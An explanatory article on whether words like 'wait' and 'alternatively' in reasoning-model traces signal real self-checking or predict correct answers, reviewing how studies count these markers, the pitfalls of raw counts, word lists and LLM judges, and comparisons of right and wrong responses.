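# Do Words Like "Wait" and "Alternatively" in AI Reasoning Traces Track Correct Answers?

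## What are reflection and transition words, and why do researchers count them?

Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. On a competition mathematics problem, the trace often runs to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Traces are full of reflection and transition words. Reflection words, such as "wait", "recheck" or "let me verify", suggest that the model is checking or doubting earlier work. Transition words, such as "alternatively" or "another way", suggest that it is switching to another approach. *SAT* (2026), a paper on shortening traces, lists the two types separately, with "check" and "wait" as reflection cues and "another approach" as a "branching" cue. Other researchers pool them. A marker is any word or phrase on a researcher's list of either type.

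In the invented trace below, a model works out how many whole numbers from 1 to 40 are divisible by 2 or 5. Reflection words are in bold and the transition word is in italics.

> There are 20 even numbers and 8 multiples of 5, so the answer is 28. **Wait**, 10, 20, 30 and 40 are in both groups, so I counted them twice. That leaves 28 − 4 = 24. **Let me verify** that: the 20 even numbers plus 5, 15, 25 and 35 make 24. *Alternatively*, I can count the numbers left out. They end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which is four in every ten, so there are 16 of them, and 40 − 16 = 24. The answer is 24.

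The raw count for this response is three markers. If the trace is 150 tokens long, the marker rate is 20 per 1,000 tokens. Unlike the rate, a raw count grows whenever a model writes more, even if its choice of words stays the same. Only "wait" introduces a correction here, while "let me verify" introduces a check that changes nothing. The model could also have subtracted the four shared numbers without using a marker, and that would still have been self-checking, which means testing or revising an earlier step.

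### How models learn to write traces

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly web pages and books. Developers can then fine-tune it on reasoning traces by training it to reproduce worked solutions token by token, so it picks up the phrasing along with the method. They can also use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on traces, is called zero-RL.

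Interest in "wait" grew rapidly with zero-RL. If this training includes no example traces containing "wait" and the reward depends only on the answer, then a rise in the word's use looks like something the model learned on its own.

### The "aha moment"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its report *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and Nature published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). One of the models it describes, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is a zero-RL model. Its reward depended on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response, and it had no instruction on how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

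The report includes part of a trace in which an intermediate version of the model tries to solve an equation with nested square roots. The model stops partway through and writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and starts squaring both sides again. Guo and colleagues describe the "aha moment" of training as a sudden increase in the use of "wait" and take it as a clear sign of the model's "self-evolution".

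Three human experts each proposed reflective words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

I think this establishes less than the phrase "aha moment" suggests, because the counts in the appendix are raw.

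*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where "wait" comes from, notes that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts of reflective words for response length. Responses lengthened throughout training. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which made responses jump in length close to the point where "wait" spiked. If responses had grown sevenfold, a sevenfold rise in reflective words would mean that their rate had not changed. The list also contains "but" and "however", which appear in any long piece of English prose.

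The training method leaves a further gap between "the word became more common" and "the word helped". For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm scored each attempt against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the whole text of a right attempt more likely, so it reinforces a "wait" that did nothing as much as one that caught an error. The rise is therefore consistent with both useful checking and a habit that merely accompanied right answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any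 reinforcement learning.

### How the count spread

Groups that set out to reproduce DeepSeek's results counted similar words. A team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then on mathematics and code together. Their report, *SRPO* (2025), sorts its markers into three groups:

- recheck: "recheck", "reevaluate", "reexamine", "rethink", "double check"
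- hesitation: "wait", "but", "maybe", "aha"
- explore: "another way", "another approach", "another method", "but how", "hold on"

Any response with at least one of these expressions counted as an "aha response". The team were surprised that the patterns became more frequent during training, and concluded that the model had developed a "self-verification" ability. This definition gives weak support for that conclusion, because a single "but" is enough to make an aha response, and a longer response has more chances to contain one. The team also credited their method to OpenAI's system card for its o1 model and to a paper by Yeo and colleagues, so the practice did not come only from DeepSeek's list.

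Researchers count these words because a simple text search can cover thousands of traces in seconds, without a human reader or a second model, and they can plot the counts against training steps. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), which tracks phrases such as "hold on" and "my mistake" during training, calls its list a "simple and interpretable proxy" for overt self-revision but grants that the list is not exhaustive. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, an overview from November 2026, still describes the "aha moment" much as DeepSeek did. Papers differ in which words they count and in how they interpret a high count.

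### Four readings of a high count

DeepSeek and the SRPO team treat the count as a measure of skill. They expect a model that writes "wait" more often to catch more of its own errors and so give more correct answers. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), for example, altered the internal workings of a small reasoning model to strengthen reflection. The average number of reflection words per response rose from 113.9 to 156.5, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.67% to 20.00%. The paper attributes the gain to reflection, but the test had only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to one more correct answer.

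Other researchers see these words as signs of wasted effort. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied traces from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and found that "wait" and "alternatively" often open a new round of reconsideration. One of their examples is a primary-school problem that asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model gets 3 almost at once. It then writes "Wait", "hold on" and "Alternatively", rereads the phrase "half that much" each time, and gets 3 again. The researchers call this rumination. In a harder example, about seating eight people round a table, the model reaches the correct answer of 720 early, but later rounds that open with "Alternatively" or "Wait" produce 240 and 480.

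If the words mostly mark rumination, a developer would want fewer of them. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a study of models compressed to use fewer computing resources, lists 50 "overthinking markers" and found that penalising them shortened traces by 12% to 23% while preserving accuracy. "Wait", "but" and "however" are on both that list and DeepSeek's. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which aims to reduce such reflection, includes "verify" and "check" among its triggers, and both are also on DeepSeek's list.

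A high count could also be a sign of doubt. The words then wouldn't make the answer better or worse, but they would appear where the model is likely to be wrong, so readers could treat them as a warning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) counts "wait, no" and "let me reconsider" as uncertainty markers. SELFDOUBT, a method that *Inherited, Not Invented* tests against others, also separates doubting from checking. It computes $h/(v+1)$, where $h$ is the number of hedging phrases and $v$ the number of verifying phrases. Six hedges with no checks give a score of 6, and six hedges with two checks give 2. A phrase like "let me verify" therefore lowers the doubt score, whereas in DeepSeek's count "verify" adds one to the same total as "wait" and "wrong".

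The last possibility is that the words are only a matter of style. DeepSeek's account of how it built R1 supports this. Human annotators rewrote traces from R1-Zero in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more traces to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned on these traces, largely because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. If a model's markers come mainly from this kind of training, their count reflects the training data, and comparing counts between models is weak evidence of which one reasons better. This concern applies most directly to R1 and to models fine-tuned on its traces, since R1-Zero was not trained on rewritten traces.

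### More is better, and fewer is better

Two papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much the readings can differ in practice. In *Reflective Recovery* (September 2026), Chen, Pi and colleagues set out to teach models to recover from mistakes. They took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off partway (halfway in the main experiments), had the model write five new continuations, and fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary traces that had reached the right answer.

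On AIME 2024, the model trained on recoveries wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the baseline, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. The two models used "let me verify" about equally often. Chen and colleagues take the differences as evidence that their model actively monitors its reasoning. Its accuracy was also somewhat higher. In the main comparison, the smaller of their two models scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and the baseline scored 54.3%.

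Those numbers could have other causes. Continuations that rescue a failing solution are likely to include phrases like "I was wrong", so the training data probably contained more of them. A model fine-tuned on that data would repeat the phrases whether or not it had become better at spotting errors. A model could also use them more often because it makes more errors. And because these are raw counts, longer traces would raise them too. The use of "let me verify" was about even, which is some evidence against a general increase in reflective language, but it doesn't show whether the model detects errors better or just imitates its training data.

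The August paper, *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), reports a contrasting result. The researchers fine-tuned models to set out the physical system (its constraints, the laws that apply, and the equations) before calculating anything. They sampled 500 responses from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, before and after this fine-tuning, and searched for expressions such as "wait", "rethink" and "verify". The number of responses containing at least one such expression fell from 309 to 5.

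Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the fine-tuned model sets the problem up correctly and needs to revise less. In their example, two buckets hang from a pulley. The original model makes a sign error and corrects it with an explicit reflection, while the fine-tuned model starts from the physical system. Both arrive at 4.43 metres per second. The fine-tuned model also did better when responses were limited to about 1,000 tokens, but the original caught up when the limit was higher.

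Accuracy changed little, however, even though nearly all the reflection words disappeared. On three physics benchmarks, the share of problems solved at the first attempt went from 51.8% to 50.3%, from 43.2% to 41.5%, and from 27.3% to 29.8%. The model may have needed less correction, as the authors believe. It may just as easily have learned a fixed layout with no place for "wait", which would be a change of style. The authors say that the link between the change in reflection and the saving in tokens needs further study.

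So one team presents more admissions of error as progress, while the other says the same of fewer reflection words. Both could be right about their own models. But each reports totals for a whole model, and we can't tell from those totals whether a trace with more markers is more or less likely to end in the right answer.

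## How are the words counted, and do the counts find real self-checking?

To count markers, a researcher has to choose a list of words, decide which spellings to accept and whether a word must open a sentence, and pick a unit for the total. Each choice can change the size of a result, and some can change its direction.

### Spelling and position

The software that splits text into tokens may treat "Wait,", "Wait" and "wait" differently, so a search for one token misses some uses of the word. *Inherited, Not Invented* turns the tokens back into ordinary text and counts every spelling, with or without a capital or comma.

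The choice of which spellings to count matters a good deal in the paper's data. The paper follows OLMo-3, a language model whose developers released saved versions (checkpoints) from many points in training. During one zero-RL run, the rate of "wait" in all spellings rose 2.5-fold, from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. Over the same run, the share written exactly as "Wait," fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, because the model increasingly dropped the comma, as in "Wait no". A search for "Wait," alone would have shown almost no change, from about 4.4 uses per 1,000 tokens (88.9% of 4.9) to 4.7 (37.5% of 12.4).

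The position of "wait" in a sentence helps to separate the interjection from the verb. The word comes first in "Wait, that can't be right" but not in "the passengers wait 12 minutes". About 90% of its uses in OLMo-3 open a sentence, both before and after reinforcement learning, so counting only those would keep most of them. It would also miss "But wait", which often introduces the same kind of doubt.

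### Presence, count or rate

If one trace has 10 markers in 2,000 tokens and another has 20 markers in 8,000 tokens, the second has twice the raw count but half the marker rate, with 2.5 per 1,000 tokens against 5. The two are equal if the researcher records only whether a trace contains a marker.

Any of these is acceptable, but reporting one and drawing a conclusion about another causes problems. Even "the rate" needs a definition when there are several traces. Pooling the two traces gives 30 markers in 10,000 tokens, or 3.0 per 1,000, while averaging their separate rates gives 3.75. Pooling gives long traces more weight. *Inherited, Not Invented* pools its traces. It also checked rates per response and per 1,000 words, which ranked its models and checkpoints in the same order.

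Sampling settings also affect the word rate. One of these, temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, it wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. *Inherited, Not Invented* therefore compares rates only between checkpoints sampled with the same settings.

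Researchers have to decide whether to count unfinished responses, since a model stuck in a loop can repeat a marker until it reaches its length limit. In another training run from the same base model, the rate of "wait" across all responses ended at 0.97 times its starting value, which is indistinguishable from no change. Across finished responses only, it ended at 1.13 times its starting value, a small but measurable rise.

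### Word lists that disagree

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, counted a response as reflective if it contained any of 17 terms, such as "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" and "try again". They tried the list on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. "Wait" made up about 97.2% of the detections, and the researchers concluded that it is a reliable indicator of self-reflection. But the figure shows only that the other 16 terms were rare, and it would be just as high if most uses of "wait" had introduced no self-checking.

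Their measure also classifies each response only as reflective or not. By this measure, about 0.6% of responses from the original pretrained model were reflective, compared with almost 100% from the fine-tuned one. This separates the two models, but it can't distinguish a fine-tuned model's trace with one "wait" from a trace with seventy.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by contrast, leaves out "wait" and "try again" because they often gave false positives. It keeps 15 phrases, such as "recheck", "double-check", "think again" and "go over the steps". Using this list would discard about 97% of what Zhu and colleagues detected in the traces they studied.

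Each word list may suit the models its makers were studying. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* mostly searched the output of base models, which wanders off topic and includes text of every kind. A model fine-tuned on reasoning traces writes "Wait" much more regularly. The favoured phrases also vary between model families, so a list based on one family's traces will undercount another's. In the base models' responses, "check again" and "double-check" were among the most common phrases in the Qwen2.5 family and "think again" was frequent in Llama models, while "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again" never appeared in the DeepSeek family.

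The most direct comparison of word lists is in *Inherited, Not Invented*, which applied three lists to the same OLMo-3 checkpoints: DeepSeek's ten reflective words, "wait" alone, and the seven keywords that Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a study of zero-RL on ten base models. Over the zero-RL run, DeepSeek's words became 1.9 times as frequent, "wait" 2.5 times, and the seven keywords 5.6 times. In a second OLMo-3 series, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, DeepSeek's words rose by only 2%, while the seven keywords rose by about 31%. The choice between these two lists would therefore determine whether a researcher reported no change in reflection or a clear increase. Everyday words on DeepSeek's list, such as "but", probably make changes in the rarer ones harder to see in the total count.

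### Precision and recall

To find out whether a list detects self-checking, someone has to read the text and compare. Two numbers summarise the comparison. Precision is the share of the detector's hits that are real, and recall is the share of the real cases that the detector hits:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true hits}}{\text{all hits}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true hits}}{\text{all real cases}}$$

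Take a detector that searches for "wait", "verify" and "check again", and run it on eight invented sentences.

| Sentence | Hit? | Self-checking? |
|---|---|---|
| The passengers wait 12 minutes for each bus. | yes | no |
| Wait, I used minutes where I need hours. | yes | yes |
| Let me verify: 4 × 15 = 60, as before. | yes | yes |
| Going back to line one, 18 × 3 is 54, not 56. | no | yes |
| The average speed is 60 km/h. | no | no |
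| If n is too small, add 1 and check again. | yes | no |
| Putting x = 3 into the original equation gives 11, as required. | no | yes |
| Wait, so now I add the two distances. | yes | no |

The detector makes five hits, and two of them are real, so its precision is 40%. It finds two of the four real cases, so its recall is 50%. Its total of five is still close to the true total of four, because the three false hits roughly offset the two misses. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that a word list works.

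Dropping "wait" from the list leaves two hits, one of them real, so precision rises to 50% and recall falls to 25%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* made this trade-off. Counting "wait" only at the start of a sentence removes just the hits about bus passengers, so precision also rises to 50%, but recall does not change. Neither rule finds the two checks that the model made without a marker. A longer list helps only up to a point, because a model can test a result by substituting it into an equation without announcing the check. When researchers prevent models from writing the listed words, the models sometimes switch to others, such as "hold on".

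The sentence about adding 1 and checking again is based on a real example in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The problem was to find a multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. The model's plan was to try values of k in turn and, if one failed, to "increase k and check again". The phrase describes a step in a search rather than a reconsideration of earlier work.

Precision figures for real uses of "wait" are scarce. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, human annotators judged 2 of 27 uses from OLMo-3's first stage of pretraining to be reflective (a precision of about 7%), and 15 of 27 from the next stage, mid-training, when the word first became common (about 56%). The researchers had decided in advance to call the mid-training uses reflective only if at least 75% passed, so they reported bare counts instead. The samples are small, but the gap is large. It supports the warning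 about "wait" in base models and shows that precision measured at one stage of training may not hold at the next.

### What "wait: 73%" measures

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model help choose the words. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, they looked for surface signs of what they call epistemic verbalization, in which a model puts its uncertainty about its own reasoning into words. They chose nine "epistemic tokens" and gave a percentage for each. "Wait" had the highest, at 73.0%, followed by "maybe" at 32.9%. "Actually", "check", "hmm", "perhaps" and "might" ranged from 12.4% down to 6.6%, while "seems" had 3.3% and "alternatively" had 1.2%.

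The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems from four reasoning models. GPT-5 picked out those in which the model had started down a wrong path, recognised the error and changed course. It then divided these corrections into those that followed an explicit sign of trouble, such as an impossible value, and those that began from suspicion alone. For each of the 782 corrections that began from suspicion, GPT-5 extracted the core phrase of one to five words that expressed the doubt, such as "wait, maybe". The percentages give the share of these phrases that contained each word. The first figure therefore means that 73% of the phrases contained "wait", not that 73% of all uses of "wait" express doubt. The percentages add up to 156% because one phrase can contain several of the words.

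So 73.0% is close to a recall figure. It covers only suspicions that led to a successful correction in a solution that ended up right, and it depends on GPT-5 having identified those cases properly. Measuring precision would require looking at every "wait", including those that led nowhere. In LIMO, a set of 800 reasoning traces that Kim and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the word appears an average of 77 times per trace. If a trace had 77 uses and one of them opened its only correction of this kind, "wait" would have perfect recall but a precision of 1 in 77 for that trace. The other 76 uses might include ordinary checks, or nothing of interest. The sample also contained no wrong answers, so the percentages can't show whether the words are more common in right answers or in wrong ones.

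"Alternatively" appeared in only 1.2% of cases, or about 9 of the 782. It is still one of the nine words on the list, so a count that adds them all up gives each "alternatively" the same weight as each "wait".

The same paper reports a "precision" of 24.4%, averaged over the four models. This figure measures how often a model's doubt was justified, but it too is easy to mistake for the precision of a word list. The researchers took 320 responses in which a model had expressed doubt without an explicit sign of error, and asked GPT-5 whether the reasoning just before that point was wrong. GPT-5 judged the reasoning sound in about three-quarters of cases. A check that finds no error is still a check, so the figure could be 24.4% even if a word list detected doubt perfectly.

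### Asking a language model instead

The usual replacement for a word list is an LLM judge, a language model that reads another model's trace and labels its steps. In principle, a judge can recognise when a model checks an answer by substitution without using any of the listed words, and can ignore irrelevant matches such as "waiting passengers".

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used GPT-4o-mini in this role and found that it also made errors. One question asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The model tried 496, found that it was not divisible by 3, moved on to 492 and stopped there. The judge labelled this self-reflection, although the model was only working through candidates in order. The researchers therefore combined the two detectors, using each to filter out the other's false positives.

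That raises precision, but requiring a keyword as well discards the reflection without keywords that the researchers had partly brought in the judge to find. The two detectors also aren't independent. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same 15 phrases as examples of explicit self-reflection and told it to assign the self-reflection label if any form of reflection is present, so it is likely to share some of the word list's mistakes.

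Zeng and colleagues put more trust in the judge. They argue that reflection keywords correlate only weakly with reflection and verification, and they had GPT-4o label four behaviours in each response: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. According to *Inherited, Not Invented*, the keyword counts and the judged behaviours diverged.

The two methods can give very different results for the same model. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B, a base model from the French company Mistral, with zero-RL, the share of responses in which GPT-4o identified verification or backtracking rose from almost none to roughly 50%. *Inherited, Not Invented* later sampled the trained model on a different set of mathematics problems and found 7 matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine ones came after the model's final answer, and the others were in garbled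 text. An example from Zeng and colleagues suggests why the results differ. The trained model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, and writes "let's try another possibility". A search for "wait" would miss this clear case of self-checking.

The judge looks like the better detector here, but disagreement alone doesn't show which detector is wrong. A similar disagreement on the OLMo-3 checkpoints had a different outcome.

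### The audit of 60 sentences

Over the OLMo-3 zero-RL run, "wait" became 2.5 times as frequent, while revisions identified by an LLM judge fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences. A revision here is a sentence that changes an earlier value, negates an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. Taken at face value, the two trends suggest that "wait" became less likely to signal an actual revision.

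*Inherited, Not Invented* then checked the judge against human labels, using 60 sentences from the base model and from a checkpoint late in the run. The sample included sentences with and without markers, and the results were weighted by how common each type was. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed on a label, without seeing any suggested answer. The main judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saw each sentence with its opening discourse word removed, so it couldn't simply react to "Wait".

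The judge labeled 26.0% of the base model's sentences and 12.9% of the late checkpoint's as revising. Humans labeled 1.3% and 15.9% as revising. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, labeled 1.5% and 12.9%, close to the human figures for both models.

The human figures are rough because they come from 60 sentences. The 95% interval for the 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The annotators also settled on joint labels, so we don't know how much they would have differed working alone. The size of the rise is very uncertain, but its direction is more believable because a second judge from a different model family also found a rise. The researchers moved their findings about revision rates out of the main text, following a rule they had set before the audit.

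The team also wrote a rule-based detector that looks for a replaced value or an explicit negation, but it agreed with the annotators much less than either judge did. In a separate experiment, they flagged passages as restating a quantity with a different value. Another language model reviewed 50 of these and confirmed a change in only 5.

### Why decent agreement allowed a reversal

Researchers usually vouch for a judge by reporting Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which judge and humans agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions, then

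$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the audit, the main judge scored 0.64 against the human labels and the second judge scored 0.71. Many papers would accept either value, and a reader couldn't tell from the small gap between them that one judge got the trend backwards.

An invented sample of 100 sentences shows how this can happen.

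| Checkpoint | Sentences | Revisions, humans | Revisions, judge | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 5 (10%) | 14 (28%) | 9 |
| Late | 50 | 15 (30%) | 11 (22%) | 4 |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 25 | 13 |

At the early checkpoint, the judge detects all 5 real revisions and adds 9 false ones. At the late checkpoint, it detects 11 of the 15 and adds none. Agreement over the whole sample is 87%. Chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.63. Revisions triple from 5 to 15 in the human labels but fall from 14 to 11 in the judge's. Kappa does not reflect this difference in trend because it doesn't account for which checkpoint each disagreement came from.

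A judge that made the same kinds of error at both checkpoints could not have caused this, however noisy it was. Let $r$ be the true share of revisions, $s$ the chance that the judge flags a real one, and $f$ the chance that it flags an ordinary sentence. The share it reports is

$$q = s\,r + f\,(1 - r) = f + (s - f)\,r$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay fixed and $s$ is larger than $f$, then $q$ rises whenever $r$ rises. Errors of this sort flatten a trend, but they can reverse it only if the error rates change between checkpoints.

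The judge's false-alarm rate fell between the base model and the late checkpoint. In the audit, humans found revisions in 1.3% of the base model's sentences, while the judge flagged 26.0%. Even if the judge caught every real revision, it must have flagged at least 25% of the ordinary sentences, and at most 1 in 20 of its flags was correct. At the late checkpoint it flagged 12.9% of all sentences, so it flagged at most about 15% of the ordinary ones. The judge's total fell because false alarms dropped by more than real revisions rose.

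Kappa can also make a judge look worse than it is when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose the humans and the judge each mark 4 sentences out of 100 as revisions, with only one in common. They agree on 94 sentences, but chance alone would give about 92, so kappa is only 0.22. In an earlier audit by the same team, revisions were rare and the main judge's kappa was only 0.19. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that rarity affects less, was 0.79. In a third set of 40 passages, where revisions were common, both measures were low for that judge (0.30 and 0.34). It found only 26.8% of the revisions the humans had marked in that set, so the low scores reflected real misses.

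The same problem can arise when researchers compare right and wrong answers instead of early and late checkpoints. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* warns that its judge was most likely to misclassify long and complex responses. If wrong answers tend to be longer and more complex, a judge with that weakness could report a difference in self-checking where none exists. To rule this out, researchers would need human labels for both groups and would have to compare the judge's false alarms and misses between the groups.

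## Do wrong answers contain more of these words than right ones?

Most studies that compare right and wrong answers find more of these words in the wrong ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the words are counted, because a model's wrong answers also tend to be longer than its right ones and are more numerous on hard tests.

### 271 against 1,830

In *Pensez*, Ha (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples in English and French, then searched its reasoning for nine keywords, including "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "however" and "verify". Ha found "wait" followed by a comma 271 times in correct responses and 1,830 times in incorrect ones. For DeepSeek R1 7B, a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the counts were 185 and 2,319. Ha concludes that the models overthink, re-evaluating repeatedly until they lose track of their reasoning.

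These totals mean little without the number and length of the responses in each group. The ratio of 1,830 to 271 is about 6.75. Suppose there were three times as many wrong responses as right ones, and the average wrong response was 2.25 times as long. Then 3 × 2.25 = 6.75, and the marker rate would be the same in both groups. Both assumptions are plausible, since Ha's model solved only 23% of the problems on AIME 2025, and some of its wrong responses repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Ha also plots the average number of keywords per response, which is higher for wrong answers, but this average accounts only for the number of responses, not their length.

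Comparing words within the table is more informative, since more responses or longer ones would raise the totals for every word. In Ha's model, "alternatively" was 53 times as common in wrong responses as in right ones (528 against 10), while "verify" was only about twice as common (34 against 16). So the link with wrong answers probably varies by word. But the counts for right answers are small, and a single response stuck in a loop can repeat one word many times.

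### Switching between approaches

The best-known early evidence on transition words comes from *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, January 2025), which studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers read QwQ's responses and collected the expressions it used to change direction, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, to find such expressions in each response and discard those that were only stylistic. They split the responses into "thoughts" at the remaining switches and counted the thoughts in each.

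They report that wrong responses had 418% more switches than right ones and 225% more tokens, using AIME 2024 to illustrate the gap. That is about 5.2 times as many switches in 3.25 times as much text, so the switching rate per token was about 60% higher in wrong responses. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over models, but it suggests that length explains most of the 418% increase and that a real difference remains.

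Wang and colleagues use the term underthinking for this pattern, in which the model drops a promising idea too soon. In their main example, QwQ starts 25 thoughts on one problem. The first thought ends after 411 tokens and could have led to the answer, but the model writes about 7,270 more tokens and finishes with a guess. They estimate that over 70% of wrong responses contain at least one thought that would have worked.

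That last figure is shakier than it looks. Two language models decided whether each thought could lead to the right answer, and they could see the right answer while deciding. In a test on 55 thoughts known to be wrong, the procedure accepted about 18% of them. If its errors were independent, a response made up of six wrong thoughts would have a

$$1 - 0.818^6 \approx 0.70$$

chance of containing at least one that the judges accepted. Judging errors could therefore produce much of the 70%. The count of switches doesn't depend on these judges, so the finding that wrong answers switch more often stands.

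### Sorting every step

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, published an analysis in April 2025 that covers reflection and transition words together. They split each response wherever the model left a blank line and sorted the resulting steps by keyword, ignoring capitals:

| Type of step | First word | Or a phrase anywhere in the step |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | "Alternatively" | "think differently", "another way", and "another" followed by "approach", "method", "solution", "strategy" or "technique" |
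| Reflection | "Wait" | "verify", "make sure", "hold on", "think again", "let me check", "seems right", "'s correct", "'s incorrect" |
| Execution | any other | none of the above |

Under these rules, "Another way is to use coordinates" is a transition and "Wait, the triangle isn't right-angled" is a reflection. Like other word lists, the rules miss checks that aren't signaled by a listed word, and they count those checks as execution.

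The researchers applied the rules to responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. As the problems got harder, the average length of a correct response grew from 1,534 to 3,323 tokens. At the same level of difficulty, wrong responses had many more steps than right ones, including more execution, reflection and transition steps. The researchers attribute most of the increase to reflection and transition, arguing that each such step usually sets off several execution steps. They then built a method to suppress reflection and transition steps.

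Grouping problems by level is better than pooling them all, but the counts don't fully support the explanation. If execution steps also rise in wrong responses, those responses are longer overall, and reflection may not make up a larger share of them. The extra execution steps could also lead to the extra reflection, because a model that can't find a solution does more algebra and so has more results to question.

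Responses that get stuck in loops may add to the gap. By default, the *SEAL* experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. The same small model scored 67.0% on MATH-500 that way and 79.9% when it sampled with some randomness. Greedy decoding makes a model more likely to repeat itself, and *SEAL* mentions endless cycles of rechecking and switching. A response stuck in such a cycle adds many reflection steps and counts as wrong because it never reaches an answer.

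### Rates per paragraph

A raw count grows with length, but an average over paragraphs need not. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, looked at the places where a model starts a new paragraph and recorded how likely it was to begin with a given word. For a trace $X$ with paragraph breaks at positions $I_X$, the score for a word $t$ is

$$p_X(t) = \frac{1}{|I_X|}\sum_{i \in I_X} p(x_{i+1} = t)$$

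If a trace has four breaks, and the model gives "Wait" probabilities of 50%, 10%, 10% and 10% at them, the score is 20%. The researchers averaged the scores separately over right and wrong traces. These are some of their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B) and QwQ-32B:

| Opening word | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% | – | – |
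| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| But | 3.7% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| First | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

"Wait" is about 1.7 times as likely to open a paragraph in R1-32B's wrong traces as in its right ones, a clear difference but much smaller than the sevenfold gap in Ha's totals. "Alternatively" is more than twice as likely to open a paragraph in wrong traces as in right ones, in both models. The dashes mark words that are not among the five the researchers list as most closely tied to wrong answers. "Wait" is missing from QwQ-32B's five, but it is on the lists for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1.

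Length still affects these scores somewhat. "First" usually appears near the start of a trace and "Therefore" near the end, however long the middle is. In a short trace, the paragraphs containing those two words make up a larger share of the total and leave a smaller share for "Wait". If traces with right answers are shorter, they would score lower on "Wait" for that reason alone.

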